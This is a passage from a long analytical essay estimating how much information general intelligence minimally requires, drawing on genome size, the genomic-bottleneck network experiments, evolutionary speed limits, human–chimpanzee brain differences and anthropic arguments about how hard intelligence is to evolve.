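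Smith then keeps 2% of each total, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% alike. This gives 6 or 81 kilobytes for what makes people intelligent. He offers four times these figures, 24 or 324 kilobytes, as a high-confidence upper bound.

Apart from the number of genes, most of the inputs are guesses. Smith's figure of 10,000 other chemicals is not based on a count. The assumption of two influences per chemical agrees only roughly with charts of known reactions, and the precision of the coefficients depends on the assumption that cells can survive changes of 24%. The equations also leave out much of the physical structure of cells and tissues. If development depends on what they leave out, the true figure could exceed Smith's "upper bound".

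Smith checks the result against an estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum. Spelling out a typical protein, a chain of 300 amino acids of 20 kinds, takes 1,297 bits. But an experiment found that about one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids could bind to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. If other protein functions are equally common among random chains, about 37 bits are enough to pick out a protein that performs a given function. Multiplying by 23,341 genes, and doubling to allow for gene regulation, gives 1.7 megabits. This is close to the bacterial model's 2.4 megabits, but the agreement is weak support because Baum's method extrapolates from one function to all of them and the doubling is another guess.

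The 2% figure is the weakest step in Smith's estimate. It measures the difference in DNA letters, but Smith applies it to a network of reactions. One changed letter might alter many reactions or none, so a 2% difference in letters need not mean a 2% difference in the network. More importantly, the result covers only what people have and chimpanzees lack. A designer would need the information that specifies a chimpanzee as well as Smith's 81 kilobytes. For comparison, one of the simplest known bacteria has a genome of about 145 kilobytes.

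Smith acknowledges this and invites readers to start from a different animal. He says mouse and human genomes are 70 to 90% similar, so starting from a mouse would make his figures 5 to 15 times larger. An estimate of the minimum complexity of general intelligence should take no animal as given and should count the whole network. That is 2.4 or 32.4 megabits, or about 0.3 or 4 megabytes. These figures suggest that the minimum could be well below 100 megabytes, but they are rough estimates, whereas the genome's length has been measured.

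### The cell that reads the DNA

Some biologists reject the calculation because DNA does nothing without a cell. In *The genome is not a computer program* (2008), the biologist P. Z. Myers criticised a software developer for describing the genome as 750 megabytes of code and comparing it with Microsoft Word. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* makes a similar point about the idea that genes "encode" an organism. Even a protein follows from its gene only if the gene's surroundings are normal.

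The objection is right that 775 megabytes is a length relative to one reference machine. Moving the description to an ordinary computer would require adding a description of the cell and the chemistry that drives it. Nobody has measured the length of that addition, but there are reasons to expect it to be modest. The genome already describes most of the molecules that read it, including the ribosomes that make proteins. The egg mainly adds information about which molecules are present at the start, in what amounts and where. Smith allows 0.16 or 2.1 megabits for the amounts but does not count the positions. The laws of physics that govern the molecules also have a short description.

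A reference machine can also contain some of the complexity being measured, like the imaginary computer with an intelligent program wired in. The cell doesn't seem to be that kind of machine. Yeast, oak trees and people all use much the same machinery to read DNA, so little of that machinery can be specific to intelligence. A human egg is more specialised than a yeast cell, but the mother's genome also directed the egg's construction.

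Protein folding doesn't add design that the DNA lacks just because it is complicated. For comparison, consider a video game that builds a landscape from a seed number. The landscape may look far more complicated than the seed. But if a player wants a particular arrangement of hills and rivers that takes 100 bits to specify, they would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it, because nothing in the game makes that arrangement more likely than others.

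A complicated decoder can make the design hard to find in the DNA, but it doesn't reduce the amount of design that the DNA has to contain. Protein folding, for example, is hard to simulate, but random DNA produces random proteins, which are almost always useless. The same applies to innate wiring. Hungry animals save energy by producing less body heat, and this response requires a connection between particular groups of neurons. Nothing in chemistry makes that connection more likely than thousands of useless ones, so some part of the DNA must specify it.

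### What a brain learns

An adult brain contains far more information than the genome could specify. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates the number of bits needed to list the connections of a brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the target of one synapse takes 37 bits, so the full list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the length of the genome in bits.

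The extra information comes from experience and chance. Experience includes everything a person learns, and it also shapes the basic layout of the brain. Steven Novella, a neurologist, writes in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that to develop properly, the visual cortex needs visual input, and the motor and language systems need to be used. He concludes that there is no such thing as a brain before its interaction with the environment.

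This is a good reason not to treat the genome as a bound on the trained system, but the bound on the learning program still holds. A newborn's genome is enough to produce a generally intelligent adult if the child gets an ordinary upbringing. A machine with an equally short learning program would need something comparable to a childhood. Details that arise by chance don't lengthen the description either, because a short random-number generator could supply different details that work just as well.

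The learning program and its input together do give an upper bound on the trained system. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* uses this to argue that adult intelligence fits in less than 300 megabytes. It estimates that an American child hears at most about 150 megabytes of language by the age of ten, and adds this to the useful part of the genome. The sum leaves out sight and touch, assuming that adult conversation contains most of what a child needs to know about the physical world. That is doubtful. Smith puts visual input alone at 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime. Blind people are fully intelligent, so not all of it can be necessary, but blind children still learn by handling objects and moving around. Nobody knows how much sensory input a child could do without.

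### The computation needed to grow a brain

The genome is short partly because development relies on chemical processes that would take an enormous amount of computation to simulate. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, and twenty years contain about 6 × 10²³ femtoseconds. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating the growth of one person to adulthood would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 10²⁶ years.

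The genome therefore doesn't prove that a 775-megabyte program could produce general intelligence on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Such a program would have to replace the chemistry with something faster to compute, such as rules that directly specify how neurons connect and learn. Those rules could be much shorter than the genome, since they could leave out how cells feed themselves and divide. They could also be longer, if replacing the chemistry takes a lot of code.

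The simulation still takes far less computation than running AIXItl, even when AIXItl is limited to programs of 1,000 bits. The genome therefore gives an intermediate point on the curve k(x, y), which relates a program's length to the time it may take. Several billion bits are enough for a general intelligence if the time limit allows a simulation of every atom in a growing body. If the reference machine is made of cells, the same number of bits is enough for a program that runs in real time.

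### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

In August 2010, Kurzweil and Myers argued in public about what the genome shows, and both mixed up questions that have different answers. Kurzweil had spoken about reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its principles well enough to reproduce them. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him as saying that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", which he inferred because its design fits in the genome. He estimated the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes, which he called "a level of complexity we can handle." According to the press report, half of this was for the brain, or 25 million bytes, equivalent to a million lines of code.

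In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers attacked the prediction that people would reverse-engineer the brain by 2020. Kurzweil replied that he had given a later date and had never proposed to do it by decoding the genome. He said he had used the genome only to set an upper bound on the complexity of the brain's design before the brain interacts with its environment.

In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that a small seed can start a process in which later interactions add more and more information. In his analogy, the number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't limit the complexity of the operating systems and games that run on it. The analogy works for trained systems, because software comes from outside the processor much as knowledge comes from outside the brain. But neither adds to the length of the original design, and Kurzweil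 had explicitly limited his claim to the design.

Myers's seed argument also groups together interactions with the environment and interactions among molecules inside the embryo. Information from the environment can make the adult brain's description longer than the genome. The molecular interactions, apart from chance, follow from the starting state and the laws of chemistry, so they add computation but don't lengthen the description. Myers was right that neurons of the same type differ in important ways that the genome doesn't specify, but those differences must then come from experience or chance, so the genome still bounds the length of the learning program.

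Kurzweil made mistakes too. He attributed the reduction from 800 to 50 million bytes to lossless compression, which preserves every base. Compressors designed for DNA reduce its size by only about a fifth, so his figure makes sense only if he also discarded DNA that has no function. He also assumed that a short design would be easy to understand. A short program can take decades to understand, especially if its effects depend on chemistry that nobody can simulate, so the bound on description length can't be used to predict when the brain will be reverse-engineered. Novella's view was closer to Myers's, partly because he doubted that one could describe the cortex as a single module repeated a billion times. Its modules have different and meaningful connections to the rest of the brain.

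### The genomic bottleneck

Zador argues that a short genome holds a good deal of specific knowledge, not only a general learning rule. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and the young dig like their biological parents even when raised by foster mothers of the other species. In Zador's view, most animal behaviour is innate, and evolution has already produced much of what AI developers leave to training.

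The genome of a simple worm, *C. elegans*, is long enough to list every connection among its 302 neurons. The human genome is too short for that, so it must contain rules for wiring neurons together. Zador calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. He suggests that the bottleneck favours rules that work across many tasks, since there is no room for a separate list for each one. Innate knowledge also has to fit in the genome, so it doesn't change the upper bound. It does suggest that a human learning program may be much longer than a bare learning rule, though some of the program's contents, such as a fear of snakes, are probably unnecessary for general intelligence.

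In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador's group later tested whether a small "genome" could specify a working artificial neural network. A large network performs a task, and a small network acts as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

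Shuvaev and colleagues first trained the large network briefly on its task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and used its output as the large network's new starting point. They repeated these steps, 500 times in the simplest experiment. Finally, they tested the large network with the connection strengths the small one had generated, without further training.

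| Task | Compression | Performance before any further training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% when fully trained |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% when fully trained |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% when fully trained |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained level | trained, uncompressed network |
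| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | close to the trained level | trained, uncompressed network |

In the 1,038-fold case, 613 numbers replaced 636,010. Random networks score about 10% on the two image tasks. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connection strengths for the digit task, accuracy fell to about 10%, so the small network had captured the pattern of the connection strengths as well as their typical sizes.

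These experiments show that a short description can specify a much larger network that works from the start. They achieve far less compression than the 600,000-fold gap between a human genome and a full list of the brain's connections, and each network has only a narrow skill, so none gives an upper bound for general intelligence. Shuvaev and colleagues give a reason to think the method could scale. The labels need only enough binary digits to distinguish the neurons, so a network with a thousand times as many neurons needs labels only about ten digits longer. The genome network can therefore grow much more slowly than the network it generates, although a large network generated this way might not perform well.

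Other groups have found similar results with different encodings. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who specified only the probability that one type of neuron connects to another. Optimising these probabilities produced networks that could control movement without training. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reviews a version in which the genome gives a range of likely strengths for each connection and the exact value is random, which is closer to how brains develop. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), small generating networks produced recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. These recurrent networks performed as well as directly trained networks on two tasks and had much more compressible connections.

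For general intelligence, the genome has to provide an ability to learn new things, and the evidence for this from Shuvaev and colleagues is mixed. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started ahead of random ones but then learned no faster. A genome trained on digits made learning to recognise clothes slightly slower. But a genome trained on CIFAR-10 helped with recognising house numbers as much as copying the whole network did, with 92 times fewer parameters. After a 50% increase in gravity in the running task, the compressed network also adapted much faster than the uncompressed one, which first had to unlearn moving by tumbling or sliding.

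## What separates human brains from other brains

The genome limits the design of a generally intelligent brain to about 100 megabytes, but most of that design is shared with brains that aren't generally intelligent. According to *So Fragile, So Human*, a 2026 review, the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. If their last shared ancestor had a brain roughly like a chimpanzee's, everything that makes the human brain different has evolved since then. Several kinds of evidence suggest that the added design was small, perhaps only kilobytes.

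### The addition and the whole

A figure of this kind is marginal, because it counts only what evolution added to a brain that already worked. Let *a* be the design of an ape and *h* the design of a human. Write K(h|a) for the length of the shortest program that turns the first into the second. Then

$$K(h)\le K(a)+K(h|a)+c$$

where c is a small allowance for joining the two programs. A small K(h|a) gives no information about K(a), and an upper bound on the minimum needs both.

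The DNA that people share with chimpanzees may be necessary for general intelligence, even though chimpanzees show that it isn't sufficient. One common argument overlooks this and leaves K(a) out. According to this argument, people share about 98.8% of their genome with chimpanzees, which aren't generally intelligent, so only the other 1.2%, or about 9 megabytes, matters for general intelligence. But if changing a few digits in *nanoGPT* produced a model that passed some test the old one failed, it wouldn't follow that the rest of the code was irrelevant.

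Leaving out the DNA that humans share with chimpanzees excludes the DNA that builds livers, which a machine could do without, but it also excludes the DNA that builds neurons and enables them to learn. Smith's choice to keep only 2% of the protein network has the same flaw.

The marginal figure is still useful because it shows how small a change can separate a system with general intelligence from one without it. If evolution mostly enlarged an existing design rather than adding new parts, then nearly all the necessary mechanisms are already in K(a).

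### Worden's speed limit

One way to estimate the addition is to ask how quickly natural selection can add design. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit on that speed that he first derived in 1995. He measures design by how far selection narrows the range of observable traits in a species. If a species goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, it has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also counts as one bit.

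Suppose each pair of parents has N offspring. In a stable population only two of them survive to reproduce, so selection can pick out at most one part in N/2. Worden's limit on the long-term gain is therefore

$$\log_2(N/2)\ \text{bits per generation}$$

This is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. It is split among all of a species' traits, so the brain gets only a fraction, which Worden sets at a tenth of a bit for illustration.

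In the same paper's example, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits would almost never appear together by chance, so the organ must evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits that each add 2%. About one animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by luck, and this group needs about 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten steps take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

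*The evolution of language by sexual selection* (Worden, 2022) concludes that there was time for only "a few kilobytes" of new brain design since language began. This figure covers at most the last 2 million years, though people sometimes apply it to the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees. With 20 years to a generation, 2 million years is 100,000 generations, enough for 12.5 kilobytes at one bit per generation or 1.25 kilobytes at a tenth of a bit. Worden's other paper gives 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. At the same rates, the 300,000 generations in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split are enough for 37 kilobytes across all traits or about 4 kilobytes in the brain.

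Worden also estimates that evolution allows about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, for the design of any animal's brain. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations in 500 million years, and the estimate allows a tenth of a bit for each. This would be a far tighter upper bound than the genome's 100 megabytes, although it leaves out whatever nerve cells inherited from the time before brains. The estimate also implies that the human addition is well under 1% of the total.

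Worden uses similar reasoning against Noam Chomsky's proposal that a single mutation gave one person the ability to combine words into nested phrases. If the ability needed 24 bits of new design, the chance that it appeared in one of about 10,000 people would be 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or 2⁻¹¹. Worden calls this one in a hundred billion, but it is about one in 2,000. Over the 10,000 generations in 200,000 years, it would happen about five times on average, so his calculation doesn't rule out a new part that needs 24 bits of design.

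### Recombination and the general bound

The physicist David MacKay published a model in 1999 with a much higher rate. As Worden describes it, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies before reproducing. If the bits start out random, the standard deviation of fitness is √G/2, and removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the average rises by about 4,000 good bits in the first generation.

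Sex lets this continue because shuffling the survivors' genes restores much of the spread in fitness, so the next round of selection can achieve a similar gain. MacKay found that the gain stays on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination, but falls to about one bit with mutation alone.

Sex can speed up the spread of useful changes, though Worden writes that he can think of no mechanism by which it could. In his example, ten changes spread one after another. If the changes are useful independently, they can all spread at the same time, because a child can inherit one from each parent. The 40 bits then take about 130 generations instead of 1,300. *Language* (2017), a paper on why speech evolved, similarly attributes the speed of evolution under selection to what the computer scientist John Holland called implicit parallelism, and calls claims of slowness "generally unsupported".

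Worden's main objection is that MacKay adds up the effects of genes. Proteins don't work that way, and neither do chains of chemical reactions, which stop if one enzyme fails. Worden says that fitness must be at least multiplicative. But multiplication alone makes little difference to MacKay's result. If each good gene multiplies fitness by the same factor, the animals with the most good genes still rank highest, so the same half survives. The objection holds only for changes that are useless until several others are in place. That might well be true of a new brain circuit, but it probably isn't true of brain size if many genes each have a small effect on it.

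Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't depend on either model of fitness:

$$\Delta D\le k\,N\,\langle C\rangle,\qquad C=\sum_g x_g\,w_g\log_2 w_g$$

D is the number of bits by which selection has shifted the likely make-up of the population away from what chance would produce, and ΔD is its increase in one generation. D is never less than the information in the animals' traits, so the bound applies to traits too. N is now the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, and the angle brackets mean its expected value. In the formula for C, x is the share of the population with genotype g, and w is that genotype's expected number of offspring divided by the average. If half the animals have no offspring and the rest have twice the average, C is 1 bit.

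Worden's limit would allow about 1 bit per generation in that case. The new bound allows 2N bits, or 20,000 in a population of 10,000. The difference comes from weak selection. A new mutation starts as a single copy, so in this population it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over by chance alone. To make its success certain in one generation, its carrier must be the only animal to reproduce. This gains about 13 bits of information for 13 bits of selection. Weak selection improves the mutation's odds only slightly, but it can gain up to N bits of information for each bit of selection, and it can act on many genes at once. Hledík and colleagues explain that earlier authors found much stricter limits because they left chance out of their models.

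Their example uses a population of 10,000 and a cost of only 0.03 bits, which allows 600 bits per generation. The table applies each rate to the 300,000 generations since the split.

| Rate | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, brain only | 0.1 | 4 kilobytes |
| Worden, all traits | 1 | 37 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, example | 600 | 22 megabytes |
| MacKay, genome of 10⁸ bits | up to about 10,000 | more than the whole genome in the model |

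Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution has sustained such a rate, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Worden's kilobytes could therefore be a fair estimate of how much evolution added, but they aren't a proven limit. The 22 megabytes are more than the 9 megabytes of DNA that differ between the two species, so the DNA difference currently puts a tighter limit on the size of the addition than the speed of evolution does.

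Recombination also invalidated an attempt to calculate the useful size of the whole genome. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky started from a rate of about one copying error per 10⁸ bases per generation and assumed that each death removes one harmful mutation. With one bit of selection per generation, a species could then protect only about 10⁸ bases, or 25 megabytes, from decay.

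Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, but it didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a species can maintain grows with the inverse square of the error rate, so it could be enough for the entire genome. According to a summary on LessWrong, animals with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so one death can remove several mutations. The formulas of Hledík and colleagues give about 7 × 10⁷ bits per bit of cost if selection on each site is strong, which is close to Yudkowsky's number of bases. If selection is weak and the population is 10,000, they give 10¹² bits, far more than the genome can hold. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thought that evolution is slow in practice, because species don't visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

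### More neurons or new parts

Humans have about 86 billion neurons, while chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion and gorillas 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* The human figure is uncertain, and *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives a range of 61 to 99 billion.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group has compared neuron counts across many mammals. The group's paper *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain fits every scaling rule found so far for primates. It has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to neurons elsewhere. This is good evidence that the human brain is an enlarged version of the same design as other primate brains. It also suggests that the enlargement took little information, because neurons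 come from precursor cells that divide repeatedly, and going from 28 to 86 billion neurons takes fewer than two extra doublings.

The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because an African elephant has more than a human. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports the suggestion that human abilities "might simply reflect" the largest total of any brain, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Only 5.6 billion were in the cortex, where humans have about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The number of neurons in the cortex is therefore a better candidate for explaining human abilities than the total.

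The human cortex also didn't grow evenly. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. This share seems to rise as primate brains get larger, so the human figure may need no special design. Even if it does, different growth settings for different regions are far simpler than new kinds of circuit.

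Some of the cells have changed too. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes experiments in which researchers transplanted human and chimpanzee neurons into other brains. The human neurons grew branches more slowly at first but ended up with more complex ones. They still developed slowly in a rodent's cortex, so the delay comes from the cells themselves. This is some evidence against the idea that human brains differ only in size, although a neuron with more branches is an altered part rather than a new one.

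### How uniform the cortex is

Enlarging the cortex would add especially little to the brain's innate description if all of it used the same learning mechanism. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that it does. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, and the essay proposes that each area learns its job from the signals it receives. On this view, the innate description of the main visual area, which contains about 200 million neurons, need be no longer than that of a much smaller area.

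The best-known evidence comes from ferrets. In an experiment the essay describes, Sharma and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That area developed detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Some blind people who navigate by the echoes of clicks process those sounds largely in areas that sighted people use for vision.

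These results have limits. The ferrets' rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex, though the essay suggests the surgery may be the cause. Cortical areas also appear in the same places in nearly every person, so the genome must at least guide which signals go where. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby go further and describe the mind as a collection of innate programs, each for a problem that human ancestors faced. Sound and vision may also be similar enough for one mechanism to learn both without being able to learn everything. The cortex holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and the essay gives separate roles to the hippocampus, the amygdala and the basal ganglia, each of which needs its own design.

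The uniformity of the cortex supports the view that evolution enlarged an existing design, because copying a module takes few extra instructions. Uniformity alone can't explain why humans differ from chimpanzees, since other mammals have the same six-layered cortex. If the cortex contains a general learning mechanism, most of that mechanism is much older than humans and belongs to K(a).

### Human accelerated regions

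To find what separates human brains from others, geneticists have studied human accelerated regions (HARs), stretches of DNA that barely changed in other animals but changed quickly in humans. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 HARs, averaging about 260 letters each. About 96% lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins, and almost half may be enhancers, which control how strongly nearby genes act.

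HARs contain few changes found only in humans, about 1.7 per 100 letters according to *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease*. That makes roughly 13,600 changed letters in all. Recording each one takes about 20 bits for its position among the HARs and 2 bits for the new letter, for a total of about 300,000 bits, or 37 kilobytes. This matches Worden's allowance for all traits since the split only by coincidence, because the two calculations share no inputs. The total is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what was added to the human brain, because changes elsewhere in the genome may matter for the brain, and some HARs seem to affect other body parts, such as limbs.

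Experiments show what a few of the changes do. Gadye, in *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, reports that Yin Shen's group at the University of California, San Francisco, grew neurons from human and chimpanzee cell lines in research published in 2025. The human neurons grew several neurites, the projections that carry signals between cells, while the chimpanzee neurons grew only one or two. When the researchers put human HARs into chimpanzee neurons, those neurons grew many more neurites. The 13,600 letters are less than a thousandth of the 1% difference between the two genomes, although Gadye writes that HARs make up a large part of it.

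An earlier experiment points to brain size. In *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, Boyd and colleagues gave mice the human version of a HAR that controls the gene FZD8. The mice's neural precursor cells multiplied more, and their cortex grew larger.

On balance, the HARs suggest that the human brain is an adjusted version of the old design. They mostly change when and how strongly existing genes act. The proteins changed little. UChicago Medicine's *Complexity constrains evolution of human brain genes* (2006) reports that genes active in the brain have evolved more slowly since the split from chimpanzees. But the extra neurites were seen in neurons grown in a dish, so nobody knows whether they make a brain more intelligent. A small change in gene control could also create a new connection between brain regions, which would count as a new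 part even without new genes.

### Capable animals with small brains

Crows make tools and solve problems in several steps with brains of about ten grams, less than a hundredth of the weight of a human brain. Birds pack their neurons densely, so brain weight understates how many they have, but they still have far fewer than apes. They also lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. Either that structure isn't necessary for these abilities, or bird brains do the same computation with a different layout.

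Crows are evidence that ability depends on a brain's design as well as its size. They provide little evidence about whether human brains gained new parts, because the ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. They also don't give an upper bound on the minimum complexity of a general intelligence, since they can't learn anything like the range of tasks that people can.

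### What culture contributes

Much of the difference in ability between people and chimpanzees may come from culture, although all these comparisons assume that it comes from their brains. People learn what earlier generations discovered, add to it and pass it on, so a person who invents nothing can still read, farm and do algebra. The economist Robin Hanson has also raised this point in debates about AI.

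History offers some support. Worden cites genetic evidence that the human breeding population stayed at around 10,000 for most of the last 2 million years. It grew large only in the last 10,000 years, after farming began, and he thinks intelligence hardly changed in that time. If so, brains of nearly the same design supported both small bands of foragers and modern cities. Population size is a poor measure of intelligence, but what people could do also changed enormously over those 10,000 years.

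Culture can't account for the whole difference, because apes that grow up around people don't acquire it. Worden notes that apes trained in language have learned hundreds of symbols at most, while people know up to 50,000 words. Some change in the brain must have made people much better at learning from each other.

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, a 2006 paper, models how such a change could start. Its simulated individuals can carry genes for learning and for larger brains, but these genes reduce their chances of survival. They can also learn ideas that help them compete for mates. At first the genes do more harm than good. After 5,000 to 25,000 generations, mental ability and ideas begin to reinforce each other, and both grow rapidly. The model shows that, under its assumptions, a sudden rise can follow a long period of little change, but it doesn't show that human evolution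 went that way.

If culture supplied much of the human advantage, the genetic addition K(h|a) could be smaller than a comparison of abilities suggests, since it only had to make people good enough at learning from others. But human intelligence would then depend more on what the brain receives after birth, and the human example wouldn't show how far the same learning program would get without people who already know a great deal. The cultural explanation also implies that the ape's brain is closer to general intelligence, so more of the necessary mechanism must be included in K(a), which none of these comparisons measures.

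## What evolution's success shows about the minimum, and what it leaves open

Evolution produced both the ape's brain and the human additions to it through random mutation and selection, without foresight. Several writers conclude from this that general intelligence can't be very hard to build. Evolution's success may also seem to imply that the design must be simple.

### The argument that engineers can match evolution

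The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly, and people later built aeroplanes. The philosopher David Chalmers argued similarly that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set the argument out in steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
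2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Engineers will therefore produce human-level AI before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept steps 1 and 4. Step 3 assumes that engineers can search for designs at least roughly as well as evolution. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives some support for this. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never did, because they can plan and use theory. But evolution had enormous populations and billions of years. Shulman and Bostrom add that optimism about engineers needs its own evidence, and that anyone with enough of that evidence wouldn't need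 the evolutionary argument.

Step 2 is the weakest. It assumes that because something happened once, it was likely to happen.

### What one example can establish

People cite evolution's success as evidence that general intelligence is possible, that it needs a design no larger than the brain's, and that it is easy to find. One example, the human brain, is enough to support the first two conclusions. The brain is generally intelligent and its innate design fits in the genome, so the minimum description length, M, is at most about 100 megabytes if a living cell reads the description.

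Neither conclusion depends on how the brain came about. If a monkey hitting keys at random had typed a program for general intelligence, the program would still work and be the same length. But we couldn't infer that another monkey would type one too. How easy a design is to find depends on how many searches fail for each one that succeeds, and we can't infer the number of failures from a single success.

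### Why the evolved design may not be the smallest

The minimum could be far smaller than the brain's design. Evolution can only modify what already exists, so old structures persist even when a fresh design would be simpler. The nerve that controls the larynx, for example, runs from the brain down into the chest and back up to the throat, even in giraffes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution doesn't aim at intelligence and can get stuck on designs that no small change improves. Much of the brain regulates breathing, temperature and hunger, which a machine doesn't need. A brain must also grow from a single cell, keep working while its cells die, and run on about 20 watts. It also produces fears and sexual drives that have little to do with reasoning.

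Harmful mutations are another reason to expect evolved designs to be compact. They can hit any useful stretch of DNA, so a species can preserve only a limited amount of it. A design that did the same job with fewer genes would be easier to maintain. But this pressure may be weak. According to the formulas of Hledík and colleagues, a species can maintain far more information than the human genome holds if selection on each site is weak. Most human DNA also seems to do nothing, so evolution doesn't remove everything it could.

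None of this gives a number for M, because the human genome would look the same whether M was 50 megabytes or 5 kilobytes. Subtracting what serves only the body would require knowing which genes general intelligence could do without. Mutation limits how much a genome can keep, but that may be much more than general intelligence requires.

### The selection effect

Step 2 has another problem, which Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, and they will always find that it evolved on their own planet. They would find this even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, provided the universe is large enough for it to evolve somewhere.

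Suppose there are a million planets with life and two theories that seem equally likely at first.

| | Easy theory | Hard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a planet with life produces intelligence | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected number of civilisations | 100,000 | 10 |
| Share of civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |

If Earth were a random planet with life, finding intelligence on it would favour the easy theory by 10,000 to 1. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this, and two rules are common.

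Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class. If the class is all intelligent beings that evolved, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whichever theory is true, so the odds stay at 50:50. This result requires enough planets that intelligence is almost certain to evolve somewhere under either theory. With only 1,000 planets, the hard theory would give about a 1% chance that any observers existed, so our existence would count heavily against it.

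Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), we favour theories on which more observers exist. If every civilisation has the same number of people, the easy theory implies 10,000 times as many observers, so its probability rises from 50% to 99.99%. This matches the answer for a random planet.

SIA can lead to extreme confidence. Shulman and Bostrom describe someone who starts out undecided between the theory that intelligence evolves easily and the theory that the odds of it evolving are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard theory by a trillion trillion to one, a user of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. Many people find it suspicious that a rule of reasoning could settle a biological question with almost no biological evidence. SIA also implies that if the universe has any chance of containing infinitely many observers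 like us, it certainly does.

Even SIA favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years, rather than the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence evolved quickly on nearly every planet, few observers would live on an old planet and see no aliens, as we do.

There is no accepted way to choose between the two rules. Without SIA, the existence of humans provides almost no support for step 2, so the evidence for it has to come from other parts of the evolutionary record.

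### What other species show

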